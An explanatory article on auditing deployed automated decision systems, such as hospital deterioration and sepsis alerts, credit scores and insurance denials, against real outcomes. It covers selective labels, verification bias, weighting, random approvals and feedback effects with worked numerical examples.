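# Checking automated decisions against real outcomes after deployment

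## What an outcome audit is and how it differs from other checks

Hospitals, lenders, insurers and public agencies use software to score people and then to approve, refuse or prioritise them. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or recommends one that staff usually follow. An outcome audit is a planned comparison of a deployed system's decisions with what later happened, such as whether the patient fell ill or the borrower repaid. When events don't clearly show the correct answer, auditors can instead use an independent judgment of it, such as a specialist's reading of the case file.

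Two widely used systems make this concrete: a hospital alert for patients who are getting worse, and a consumer credit score.

### From input to outcome

The hospital alert is the Epic Deterioration Index, from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. The software recalculates the index every 15 minutes from data in the patient's record, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. Epic trained the index on deaths, intensive care transfers and resuscitations, and has not published how it works.

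Suppose a woman on a surgical ward has a rising heart rate at two in the morning, and her early warning score climbs to 58. This is above the hospital's threshold of 54, so the software alerts a nurse on the rapid response team, who examines her and decides whether to call a doctor. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) studied that threshold, among others, on the wards of seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven Health System. It checked whether patients were transferred directly to intensive care or died on the ward within 24 hours of a score. The hospital would know by the next night whether either had happened to this woman.

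A credit decision goes through the same steps much more slowly. A man applies for a card, and the lender buys a score computed from his credit file. Suppose the lender uses a cutoff of 670, as ABA Banking Journal (2018) did in a comparison of old and current scores. The man scores 684 and is approved within seconds, but the outcome takes two years. Scores built on credit-bureau files predict whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on any obligation in the following 24 months, according to *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?*, an explanation by the scoring company VantageScore. If the man pays his card bill every month but stops paying for his car, he therefore counts as a bad payer, even though the card lender lost nothing.

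### The parts of an audit

An outcome audit needs a decision record, an outcome, a rule for matching the two, a sample, and someone with the power to act on the result.

The record has to include more than the score. *Evaluating AI-Enabled Clinical Decision and Diagnostic Support Tools Using Real-World Data* (Zusterzeel, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) lists the software's output, its inputs, the observed outcome or another comparator, and the demographic details that auditors need to compare groups of patients. To judge the effect on patients, auditors also need to know whether staff acted on the output and what else they did. If the woman on the surgical ward is well the next day, the alert may have been false, or the nurse may have got to her in time. An auditor cannot tell which happened without a record of what the nurse did.

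Outcomes can be hard to define precisely. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another Epic product, an alert for sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection), across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The study used a standard definition under which a patient has a suspected infection only if staff took a body fluid culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore do not count as sepsis cases, even though they include the misses an auditor would most like to find. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that automated labels of this kind agree imperfectly with physicians' manual review.

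The matching rule determines which decision is paired with which outcome, and over what period. It can change the result by a factor of ten. At each health system, Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that the software flagged 60% of sepsis patients before onset. Counted by hospital stay, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they kept the same thresholds but counted each 15-minute score separately, only 2% to 4% of flagged scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Both figures are correct. The first is useful to a manager who wants a daily watchlist, while the second is closer to what a nurse who must respond immediately experiences. An auditor who picks the rule after seeing the results can make the same software look acceptable or useless.

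The sample is the set of decisions that auditors check. If a hospital reviews only its alerts, it will learn a lot about false alarms but nothing about the patients who triggered no alert.

Banking has the clearest language about the person with the power to act. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "outcomes analysis" as the comparison of a model's outputs with corresponding real-world outcomes. It also calls for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about a change. The guidance replaced the 2011 version in April 2026 and is advisory, so a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. In medicine, *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes what the change might be. A developer can retrain the model or move its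 threshold. A hospital usually can't retrain the model, but it can add human oversight, restrict the system's use or switch it off.

### Where other checks stop

Organisations already check their software in several ways, and some of these go by the name of audit.

Testing before deployment uses past cases and sometimes adds a silent period, in which the software runs live but staff do not see its scores. Good results at this stage often do not hold at other sites. Zusterzeel and colleagues describe a sepsis model that performed well at the three sites where its developers built it, but detected too few cases at an outside academic hospital. A common measure for such models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen patient who fell ill above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring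 gives an AUROC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found values from 0.47 to 0.83.

Trusting a pre-release test can also make its faults harder to detect. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which concerns products built on large language models, points out that teams that trust an offline test to decide which changes go live stop running live experiments on the changes it approves. They therefore stop collecting the outcomes that would reveal a fault in the test. The paper proposes running live experiments on a random fraction of the approved changes anyway.

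Input monitoring looks for drift, a change over time in the cases, the data or the link between data and outcome. Software can compare this month's patients or applicants with last year's without knowing how any of them fared, which makes the method easy to run. But it can miss a change in the link between data and outcome. If a recession begins, for example, applicants with the same files as last year's may start to miss payments. The inputs look the same, but the score is now too optimistic. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates tests for data shift from tests for performance. If *M*₀ is the system's performance before deployment, *M*₁ its performance now and τ the largest acceptable drop, the performance test checks whether *M*₀ − *M*₁ exceeds τ. Calculating *M*₁ directly requires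 outcomes. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

Complaints come from real cases, and Liu and colleagues suggest user feedback and registers of adverse events as sources of "weak labels" where nobody routinely collects the correct answer. They also want auditors to state the limits of such labels, which are severe. A low complaint count is poor evidence of a low error rate, because a refused applicant cannot show that he would have repaid, and a patient's family may never learn that the hospital had an alert that failed to sound.

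A fairness audit compares how a system treats different groups, often once and on old or artificial data. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audited hiring systems using synthetic résumés, a sensible way to hold everything else constant. Because synthetic applicants never start work, the experiments do not establish predictive validity for employment outcomes, which the paper lists among its limitations. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that regulators require evaluation against meaningful outcomes where the system operates, instead of a fixed audit procedure. An outcome audit should also compare groups, but it has to go back to real cases as they accumulate.

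The remaining check, staff approval of individual recommendations, is the hardest to separate from an outcome audit. Suppose the alert sounds for the woman on the surgical ward, and a doctor agrees that she is deteriorating and moves her to intensive care. The log now contains the alert and the doctor's agreement, but not whether she did well or whether she would have been fine where she was. A transfer to intensive care is also one of the two events that Edelson and colleagues count as deterioration, so the doctor's agreement has produced the outcome that marks the alert as correct.

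Wong and colleagues face the same problem with sepsis. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders count towards the definition of sepsis, and they concede that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the model was introduced, and an earlier version had already been sending alerts at every site. This is somewhat reassuring, but the overall rate could have stayed level while diagnoses moved from patients without an alert to patients with one. Zusterzeel and colleagues warn more generally that a recorded diagnosis may be unreliable for comparison if the software influenced it. Where no usable outcome exists, they suggest having experts reach a consensus from the health records. It would help if those experts could not see the software's score.

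### One thousand decisions

Edelson and colleagues' results for the Epic index at a threshold of 54 cover 362,926 hospital stays. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, with one decision per stay (an alert at some point, or none), they look like this:

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 25 | 80 | 105 |
| No alert | 21 | 874 | 895 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

The 80 patients who were flagged but did not deteriorate are false positives, and the 21 who deteriorated without an alert are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the software flagged, here 25 of 46 (54%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who deteriorated, here 25 of 105 (24%).

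Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 899 out of 1,000. A system that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would be right 954 times. When the event is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how many people are healthy.

Lowering the threshold reduces missed patients but increases false alarms. At a threshold of 41, the same software would have flagged 335 of the 1,000 patients and caught 38 of the 46. Missed patients would have fallen from 21 to 8, while false alarms would have risen from 80 to 297. No statistic can determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how harmful a missed case is and how many false alarms a ward can handle before nurses start ignoring them. A hit in the table also doesn't guarantee a useful warning. At the threshold of 54, the median warning was one hour, counting missed patients as zero hours.

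For the credit score, a positive is a prediction of default, which leads the lender to refuse the loan. A false negative is a borrower whom the lender approved and who defaulted. A false positive is an applicant whom the lender refused but who would have repaid. The lender's books contain no record of these refused applicants.

A system is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% have the event. Suppose the hospital's software had given each of the 105 flagged patients a 40% risk. About 42 of them should then have deteriorated, but 25 did, so the stated risks would have been too high. The software could still have ranked the patients correctly by risk. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk needs both calibration and correct ranking.

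Lenders often express observed frequency as odds. ABA Banking Journal compared accounts that crossed the 670 cutoff between an older score and a current one. Accounts that rose above the cutoff had repayment odds of 15.5 to 1 over the next 24 months, so about 6% went bad. Those that dropped below it had odds of 5.7 to 1, so about 15% went bad. A lender using the older scores would have refused the safer group and approved the riskier one, and could have measured how much that mistake mattered only from the later repayments.

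Auditors need to choose their measures in advance, since different measures can support opposite verdicts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the software's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated across groups. Both claims can be true of the same system when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

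A good average can also hide a group for whom the system fails. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients were on one ward, and 10 of them deteriorated. The software flagged 2 of those 10, along with 3 patients on the ward who stayed well. Sensitivity on that ward is 20%, against 64% for everyone else. Accuracy there is 89%, almost the same as the hospital's 90%, so an auditor who compared only accuracy across wards would miss the problem.

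The Yale data contain a milder version of this. The index had an AUROC of 0.808 across all seven campuses and 0.727 at the one labelled F. Campus F supplied only 3% of the stays, so it hardly moved the average. It also had the oldest patients and the highest rates of intensive care transfer and death. (Edelson and colleagues list a software vendor, AgileMD, among their affiliations, which is a reason for some care with a study that ranks a rival's product near the bottom. The overall figure holds up, though: *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.79, and Epic's own is 0.80.)

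An audit that compares only the usual demographic groups may miss other patients the model fails. Wong and colleagues found no major disparity by age, sex, race or ethnicity that was independent of differences in how common sepsis was. But the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The alert did not protect them, and its sensitivity figure does not include them. An auditor who examines enough small groups will also find a poor result in one of them by chance. Liu and colleagues advise treating a poor subgroup result as tentative until it is confirmed in a larger sample.

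### Why outcomes are hard to use

Auditors often can't fill in the table that all of this depends on. Some outcomes never appear. The company FICO builds its credit score by comparing two snapshots of a person's credit file taken 24 months apart. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that the company can classify only people who had some credit to repay in between. An applicant whom every lender refuses therefore has no outcome to record, a problem known as selective labels. Other outcomes appear, but the decision has altered them, as when a nurse responds to an alert and prevents the collapse it predicted. This effect, called performativity, can make a useful alert look false.

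Outcomes can also come too late to be of much help. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes one aim of monitoring as minimizing exposure to a faulty model, but a lender that waits 24 months to see whether borrowers default will have made two years of loans in the meantime. The lender can instead use early missed payments as a surrogate label, if it is willing to assume that they predict later default.

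Checking also takes staff time. Wong and colleagues could cover 227,091 encounters because a computer applied the definition of sepsis to the records. Physician review is the better standard, but at ten minutes a record it would have taken about 38,000 hours, or some 19 years of one physician's full-time work. The ten minutes is a guess, and probably a low one.

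## Outcomes that are never observed

A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, a problem known as selective labels. When an approved borrower defaults, the loss appears in the accounts and somebody may ask why the score was so high, but the lender gets no such signal when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It can therefore learn from its bad approvals but not from its bad refusals. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him.

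The unobserved cases can easily outnumber the observed ones. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender. Of these, 53,367 became loans with a known result, and 8,644 of those loans (16%) defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2.2% if all the others had repaid and 88.6% if they had all defaulted. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

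The gap also pushes lenders to raise their cutoffs, because their records show when an approved applicant defaults but never when a refused applicant would have repaid. Lenders can compare approval rates between groups without knowing any outcomes, but they can't tell whether the applicants they refused in one group would have repaid more often than those they refused in another. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

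### Patients who never get the confirming test

The same problem occurs in medicine when only patients who test positive get the confirming test. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias. In the earlier table of 1,000 hospital stays, the software flagged 25 of the 46 patients who deteriorated. If the hospital had learned the outcomes of only the flagged patients, the 21 missed patients would have been absent from the data, and the measured sensitivity would have been 25 out of 25. The positive predictive value would still have been correct, because it is calculated only from flagged patients.

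A tumour exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and may turn up later in another hospital's records, whereas a refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the repayment outcome never exists. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats these as two separate versions of the problem, and the remedies available to an auditor depend on which one applies.

An audit of tested patients can be badly wrong about untested ones. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from an emergency department to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The training data included only patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. Among such patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits in which the patient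 had neither a catheter examination nor a stress test, and checked for major cardiac events within 30 days. The AUROCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than random scoring.

Some heart disease does not show on an ECG. A doctor who sees a normal ECG will usually order a catheterization only if something else worries her, such as severe pain or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore sicker than most patients with normal ECGs, and a model trained only on tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a danger sign. Among untested patients, a normal ECG is usually a sign of lower risk.

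Schubert and colleagues checked this with models trained on patients in Chongqing. One model predicted unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal. Among the untested patients, the rate of cardiac events fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth. A second model predicted fully or nearly blocked arteries, which ECGs show more clearly, and its scores showed the reverse pattern, with the rate rising from 2.7% to 30.5%. Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for missed disease, which would explain some loss of accuracy but hardly why the two models ranked the same patients in opposite directions.

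### Three ways for outcomes to go missing

The reason outcomes are missing affects what an auditor can recover. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated different reasons for missing outcomes, using 10,000 artificial patients and a perfectly calibrated model. They then measured the model's performance on the observed outcomes alone.

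| Outcomes the auditor sees | AUROC (true value 0.84) | Positive predictive value (true value 0.75) | Apparent calibration |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All patients without the event, half of those with it | 0.84 | 0.61 | Predicted risks look too high |
| All patients with the event, half of those without it | 0.84 | 0.86 | Predicted risks look too low |

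If outcomes go missing purely at random, as in the first row, the auditor can estimate everything and loses only precision.

In the next two rows, whether an outcome is observed depends on recorded features. Patients with the same features have the same risk whether or not their outcome is observed, so calibration is not distorted. However, the observed patients are not a representative mix, which distorts the AUROC and the predictive value. An auditor can correct the mix if every kind of patient had some chance of being observed.

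The last two rows are examples of the hardest case, in which visibility depends on something outside the recorded features. In those rows it depends on the outcome itself, and the AUROC happens to be unaffected. In the ECG study, doctors acted on both the ECG and information the model didn't have, and the ranking reversed. In such cases the records alone give only a range, and an auditor needs outside information to narrow it.

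*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses published cancer rates to help estimate breast cancer risk among untested women. It studied 54,746 women up to the age of 45, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of the women with a mammogram were diagnosed with cancer. The test results alone are consistent with any cancer rate among the untested women, from zero to 100%. But according to published statistics, the rate for all such women is about 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested. Lenders can't do the same for refused applicants, because no registry records how many of them would have repaid their loans.

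A lender whose software makes every decision has a record of all the information the software used, so it avoids the hardest case, in which decisions depend on unrecorded information. But if the software applies a fixed cutoff, the lender has no outcomes for applicants below it, because it approved none of them.

### Estimating from the records

Consumer lenders have traditionally used reject inference to deal with the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, describes it as a set of techniques that assign labels to rejected cases. In a simple version, the lender builds a score on approved applicants, uses it to predict which refused applicants would have defaulted, and adds the predictions to the data as if they were observed outcomes. This works only if refused applicants behave like approved ones with similar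 files. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested an assumption of this kind in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

Auditing rejections with a model built on approved applicants is close to circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, built a scorecard on approved applicants and ran it on 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk, and the study concludes that the original underwriting was "appropriately conservative". But without repayment records for those 264 businesses, the result shows only that the scorecard and the underwriters count the same features against applicants, and both could be wrong.

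*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes only where human experts consistently make the same decision. This works only if the experts are right when they agree. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve a score. Correcting the evaluation was more promising, and using the corrected figures to set the acceptance rate raised profit by about 8%.

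Inverse-probability weighting makes no guesses about individuals. It gives each observed case a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being observed:

estimate = Σ(*mᵢ* / *pᵢ*) ÷ Σ(1 / *pᵢ*)

Both sums run over the observed cases. The term *mᵢ* is the quantity the auditor wants to average, such as 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and *pᵢ* is the probability that case *i*'s outcome is observed.

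Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications in a strong band and 1,000 in a weak one. It approves 800 of the strong applicants and 200 of the weak ones, and 40 borrowers in each band default. The raw default rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. With weighting, each strong borrower counts 1.25 times and each weak borrower 5 times, so the estimate for all 2,000 applicants is (50 + 200) ÷ 2,000, or 12.5%.

The 12.5% is right only if the 200 weak applicants were typical of their band. If a loan officer picked them because they made a good impression, the other 800 were probably worse. Schubert and colleagues tested this weakness in a simulation. Weights based on the true selection probabilities, which included the information hidden from the model, prevented the ranking from reversing, but weights based only on the model's own input did not.

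Weighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of its outcome being observed, and LendingClub's data don't meet that requirement. Mansouri counted 180,903 applications with scores below 660, the lender's minimum, and none became a loan, so weighting can't estimate whether those applicants would have repaid. This problem helps explain why standard corrections often fail even when no unrecorded factor is involved, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues.

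The fallback is to report bounds. The widest ones, like the 2.2% to 88.6% above, require no assumptions but are rarely much use. Mansouri narrows them by assuming a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of the event can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded features. As a rough example, suppose all the LendingClub applicants are treated as one group and Γ is 2. The refused applicants' odds of default then lie between half and twice those of the borrowers. Their default rate would be between 9% and 28%, and the rate for all applicants between 10% and 26%.

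Γ has to be chosen using information from outside the data, and a wrong choice can invalidate the estimate. Mansouri hid about 55% of the known LendingClub outcomes in 20 different ways, with a true Γ of 3, and tried to estimate each model's average loss on its worst predictions. The estimated range missed the true value in every trial when the assumed Γ was below 2. With the correct Γ and an allowance for sampling error, the range contained the true value in 19 or 20 of the 20 trials.

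Lakkaraju and colleagues developed another method, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. An auditor can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 that the software considers riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Both groups were released, so their outcomes were observed. The judges must have similar caseloads, and the method can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also stops working once a single system with a single cutoff replaces the judges, because leniency no longer varies.

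### Withholding some alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues instead tried deciding some cases at random. They trained three models on Stanford patient records, one each to predict whether a haematocrit, troponin I or sodium blood test would come back abnormal. If a model's prediction was nearly certain, an alert would advise the doctor not to order the test.

When doctors follow such an alert, the laboratory never produces the result. The missing results are the ones that were easiest for the model to predict, so the remaining data make the model look worse than it is. In a simulated deployment on 10,000 tests for each model, measured AUROC was up to 20% below the true figure. Corbin and colleagues warn that a team unaware of this bias might scrap a successful tool.

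Their remedy is to withhold a small random share of the alerts. If the software withholds 5%, doctors order tests for those patients as usual, and each result gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. The weighted estimate recovered the true AUROC at every alert threshold they tried. The weighting works because the hospital sets the probability of withholding an alert, so it doesn't have to guess why doctors follow some alerts and ignore others. Withholding a smaller share makes the estimate noisier, because each result represents more patients. The deployment was only simulated, so the study can't show whether real doctors would order tests differently once they knew that some alerts were missing.

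### Retraining on approved applicants

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed population. In practice, people respond to a lender's rules, and the lender retrains its model on whoever applies next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) combines selective labels with this feedback, known as performativity. Earlier theory had shown that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, one that best fits the population it produces, but that theory assumed the lender sees every outcome.

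Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining on approved applicants alone can end as far as mathematically possible from the stable model, even if applicants don't change their behaviour in response to the rules. In their example, put in lending terms, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to type A and the rest to type B, and the first model scores type B slightly higher. The lender therefore approves only type B, and all of them repay. The model can raise its estimate for one type only by lowering its estimate for the other, so each repayment by type B makes type A look less likely to repay. After retraining, the model gives type A the highest probability of default its settings permit, even though no borrower has defaulted.

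One remedy uses real outcomes for approved applicants and a worst case for refused ones. It limits the worst case by assuming that the probability of repayment can't change faster than a fixed rate as applicants' profiles change. A refused applicant who closely resembles approved ones must then have a similar chance of repaying. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants a round and 400 rounds of retraining, the average range for a refused applicant's chance of repaying narrowed to between about 16% and 24%. The resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on every outcome.

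The main experiments assume that the lender knows the fixed rate, which it can't learn from approved applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgment or from a sample of applicants accepted at random. Estimates from random acceptance improved slowly with sample size. The true value was 0.15, but the average estimate was 0.457 from 200 applicants and 0.207 from 10,000. An overestimate errs on the safe side because it makes the ranges too wide. The lender needs far fewer random approvals to estimate only how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

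### Approving some refused applicants at random

Suppose a lender declines 4,000 applicants. A computer picks 200 of them at random, the lender approves them, and 30 default. The estimated default rate among the declined is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Its standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), about 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. So about 3,400 of the 4,000 would have repaid, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 3,600.

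This method requires no model of refused applicants, but the selection must be random. If loan officers choose the 200 most promising files, the 15% describes only those files.

These 3,400 people are false positives as defined earlier, but refusing them was not necessarily a bad business decision. Suppose the lender earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on a default. It breaks even at a default rate of 300 ÷ 3,300, or about 9%. At a default rate of 15%, lending to the whole group would have lost money, but some of its members may still have been worth approving. If 3 of the 50 sampled applicants nearest the cutoff defaulted, their estimated default rate would be 6%, which is below break-even. With only 50 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so the lender would have a good reason to sample more applicants near the cutoff.

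On the same figures, the 30 defaults cost $90,000 and the 170 repaid loans bring in $51,000, so the audit costs $39,000, or $195 for each applicant sampled. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, asks when such spending is worthwhile if all applicants have the same recorded characteristics. A lender that values early profits more than later ones should approve people until the results look bad enough, and then stop for good. After that it gets no more outcomes, so it can't correct a mistaken belief about the applicants. A lender that cares about its average return over an unlimited future should always give applicants some chance of approval. This doesn't determine how many people to approve, because almost any cost of learning averages out to zero over an unlimited future.

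The ethical objections are more serious than the cost. Thirty people who would otherwise have been refused end up in default, which can damage their credit for years. They asked for the loan, but probably didn't know the lender expected them to struggle. The lottery also leaves 3,800 people without a loan who were no riskier than the 200 who got one. This second objection seems weaker than the first, since those 3,800 would have been refused anyway and the results might help later applicants like them. Where the law requires lenders to check that a customer can afford a loan, approving someone who fails the check could also be illegal.

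A lender can reduce the harm from random approvals by approving one in ten applicants just below the cutoff and one in a hundred far below it, then weighting the results by 10 and 100. It can also exclude the riskiest applicants, but it will then learn nothing about them. Smaller loans also limit the harm, but loan size can affect repayment, so the results may not apply to the loan the applicant wanted. Random approval seems reasonable for small unsecured loans near the cutoff, but much less so for loans that could lead to someone losing their home.

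### Random checks in medicine

The closest medical counterpart is a confirming test for a random sample of patients whom the software rated as low risk. In one way this is easier to justify than a random loan, because the test can reveal a disease the patient already has and may lead to treatment. The harm comes from the test itself. It is small for a blood sample or a second reading of a scan, but putting a catheter into the heart of someone who seems healthy, just to audit software, would be very hard to defend. Following patients for 30 days, as Schubert and colleagues did, is a sensible substitute.

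Randomly withholding alerts is riskier, and whether it is acceptable depends on what the alert does. Withholding an alert from Corbin and colleagues' software may lead to an unnecessary blood test, whereas a patient may die if a hospital withholds a sepsis alert.

Rare diseases also require large samples. If a hospital tests 200 low-risk patients and finds no disease, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Among 10,000 such patients, that would be 150 missed cases.

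### Appeals against insurance denials

Appeals appear to give insurers a ready-made way to check their denials, because a reviewer may overturn a denial that a patient challenges. In 2023 families of patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of US public health insurance for older people, sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families treat the high share of denials reversed on appeal as evidence of the software's error rate. UnitedHealth disputes that the software makes coverage decisions.

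A reversal rate can't show by itself how many of an insurer's denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, 100 patients appeal, and 90 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the 9,900 unappealed denials were all correct, to 99.9%, if they were all wrong. Similarly, LendingClub's approved loans are compatible with almost any default rate among its applicants.

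People who appeal probably have stronger cases on average than people who don't, so the reversal rate is likely to overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. But a patient who is very ill, or has no relative to handle the paperwork, may drop a strong case, so the lack of an appeal doesn't show that a denial was correct. Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. A reviewer may see documents that the insurer didn't have at the time, or the insurer may give way because a dispute would cost more than the care.

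The insurer could estimate the error rate without paying for any extra care, because an independent clinician can judge from a patient's file whether the care was necessary. Suppose clinicians review a random 200 of the 9,900 denials that nobody appealed and find that 40 of them, or 20%, were wrong. That suggests about 1,980 wrong denials among the 9,900. If the 90 denials reversed on appeal were also wrong, the total is about 2,070 out of 10,000. The error rate would then be about 21%, far from both the 90% of appeals that were reversed and the 0.9% of all denials that were reversed.

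## Outcomes changed by the decision itself

A clinician can review a denied insurance claim months later, because the denial doesn't alter the medical facts in the file. Hospital alerts are harder to check because they are meant to change what happens next. If an alert leads staff to prevent the predicted emergency, the records will show no emergency, and the alert can look like a false alarm.

In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients would deteriorate under usual care. The hospital's software flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat all 200, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80.

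| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged and stayed well | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The software gave every patient the same score in both columns. Only the treatment differs, and better treatment would make the software look even worse. If staff saved 70 of the 80, measured sensitivity would fall to 33% and positive predictive value to 5%. If they saved all 80, both would be zero.

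In general, suppose the software flags *F* patients, of whom *T* would deteriorate under usual care, and misses another *M*. If treatment saves a share *s* of the *T* patients, then:

observed sensitivity = *T*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*T*(1 − *s*) + *M*)

observed positive predictive value = *T*(1 − *s*) ÷ *F*

An auditor who knew *s* could calculate the true figures. But *s* depends on what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, which no hospital record contains.

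The mistake can also do harm if the hospital acts on it. Suppose the software gave the flagged patients a 40% risk. Only 20% deteriorated, so the predictions look twice as high as they should be. A model retrained on these records will give such patients a 20% risk. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, staff will no longer get alerts for such patients, nobody will treat them early, and 40% of them will deteriorate.

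### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Conversely, a prediction looks more accurate than it is when it leads staff to give less care. In a hypothetical group of 200 intensive care patients with severe brain injuries, software labels 100 as unlikely to survive. With full treatment, 60 of those 100 would die, as would 20 of the other 100. The label's actual positive predictive value is therefore 60%, and its sensitivity is 75% (60 of 80).

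Doctors who trust the label withdraw life support from 50 of the 100 labelled patients. If those 50 are a typical mix, 30 would have died anyway and 20 would have lived. Deaths among labelled patients rise from 60 to 80. Measured positive predictive value and sensitivity both rise to 80%, because 20 people who could have survived died. If the doctors withdrew life support from all 100, the label would never appear wrong.

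Misleadingly good figures seem more dangerous than misleadingly poor ones, because a hospital that sees poor figures may at least investigate, while good ones give it no reason to. As with refused borrowers, the people who would have proved the prediction wrong are missing from the data. Withdrawing life support can still be the right decision, and often follows the patient's wishes, but an auditor needs to know when and why doctors withdrew it and whether they had seen the score. Hiding the score from the treating doctors during an evaluation would remove its influence on their decisions.

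Milder cases are probably common. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, warn that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient if its software has rated that patient as likely to return. A lender that charges risky borrowers more interest also raises their payments, which can make default more likely.

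### Accuracy and benefit

An auditor can ask whether a score predicts what would happen to patients under usual care, or whether using the system improves their outcomes. An accurate score won't improve outcomes if staff already know which patients are in danger, or if no treatment works. Patients may still benefit from a mediocre score if it prompts an experienced nurse to check on them.

In the example of 200 flagged patients, the system reduced deteriorations from 100 to 60. Neither sensitivity nor positive predictive value measures that benefit. To measure it, the hospital needs to know how similar patients fare without the system.

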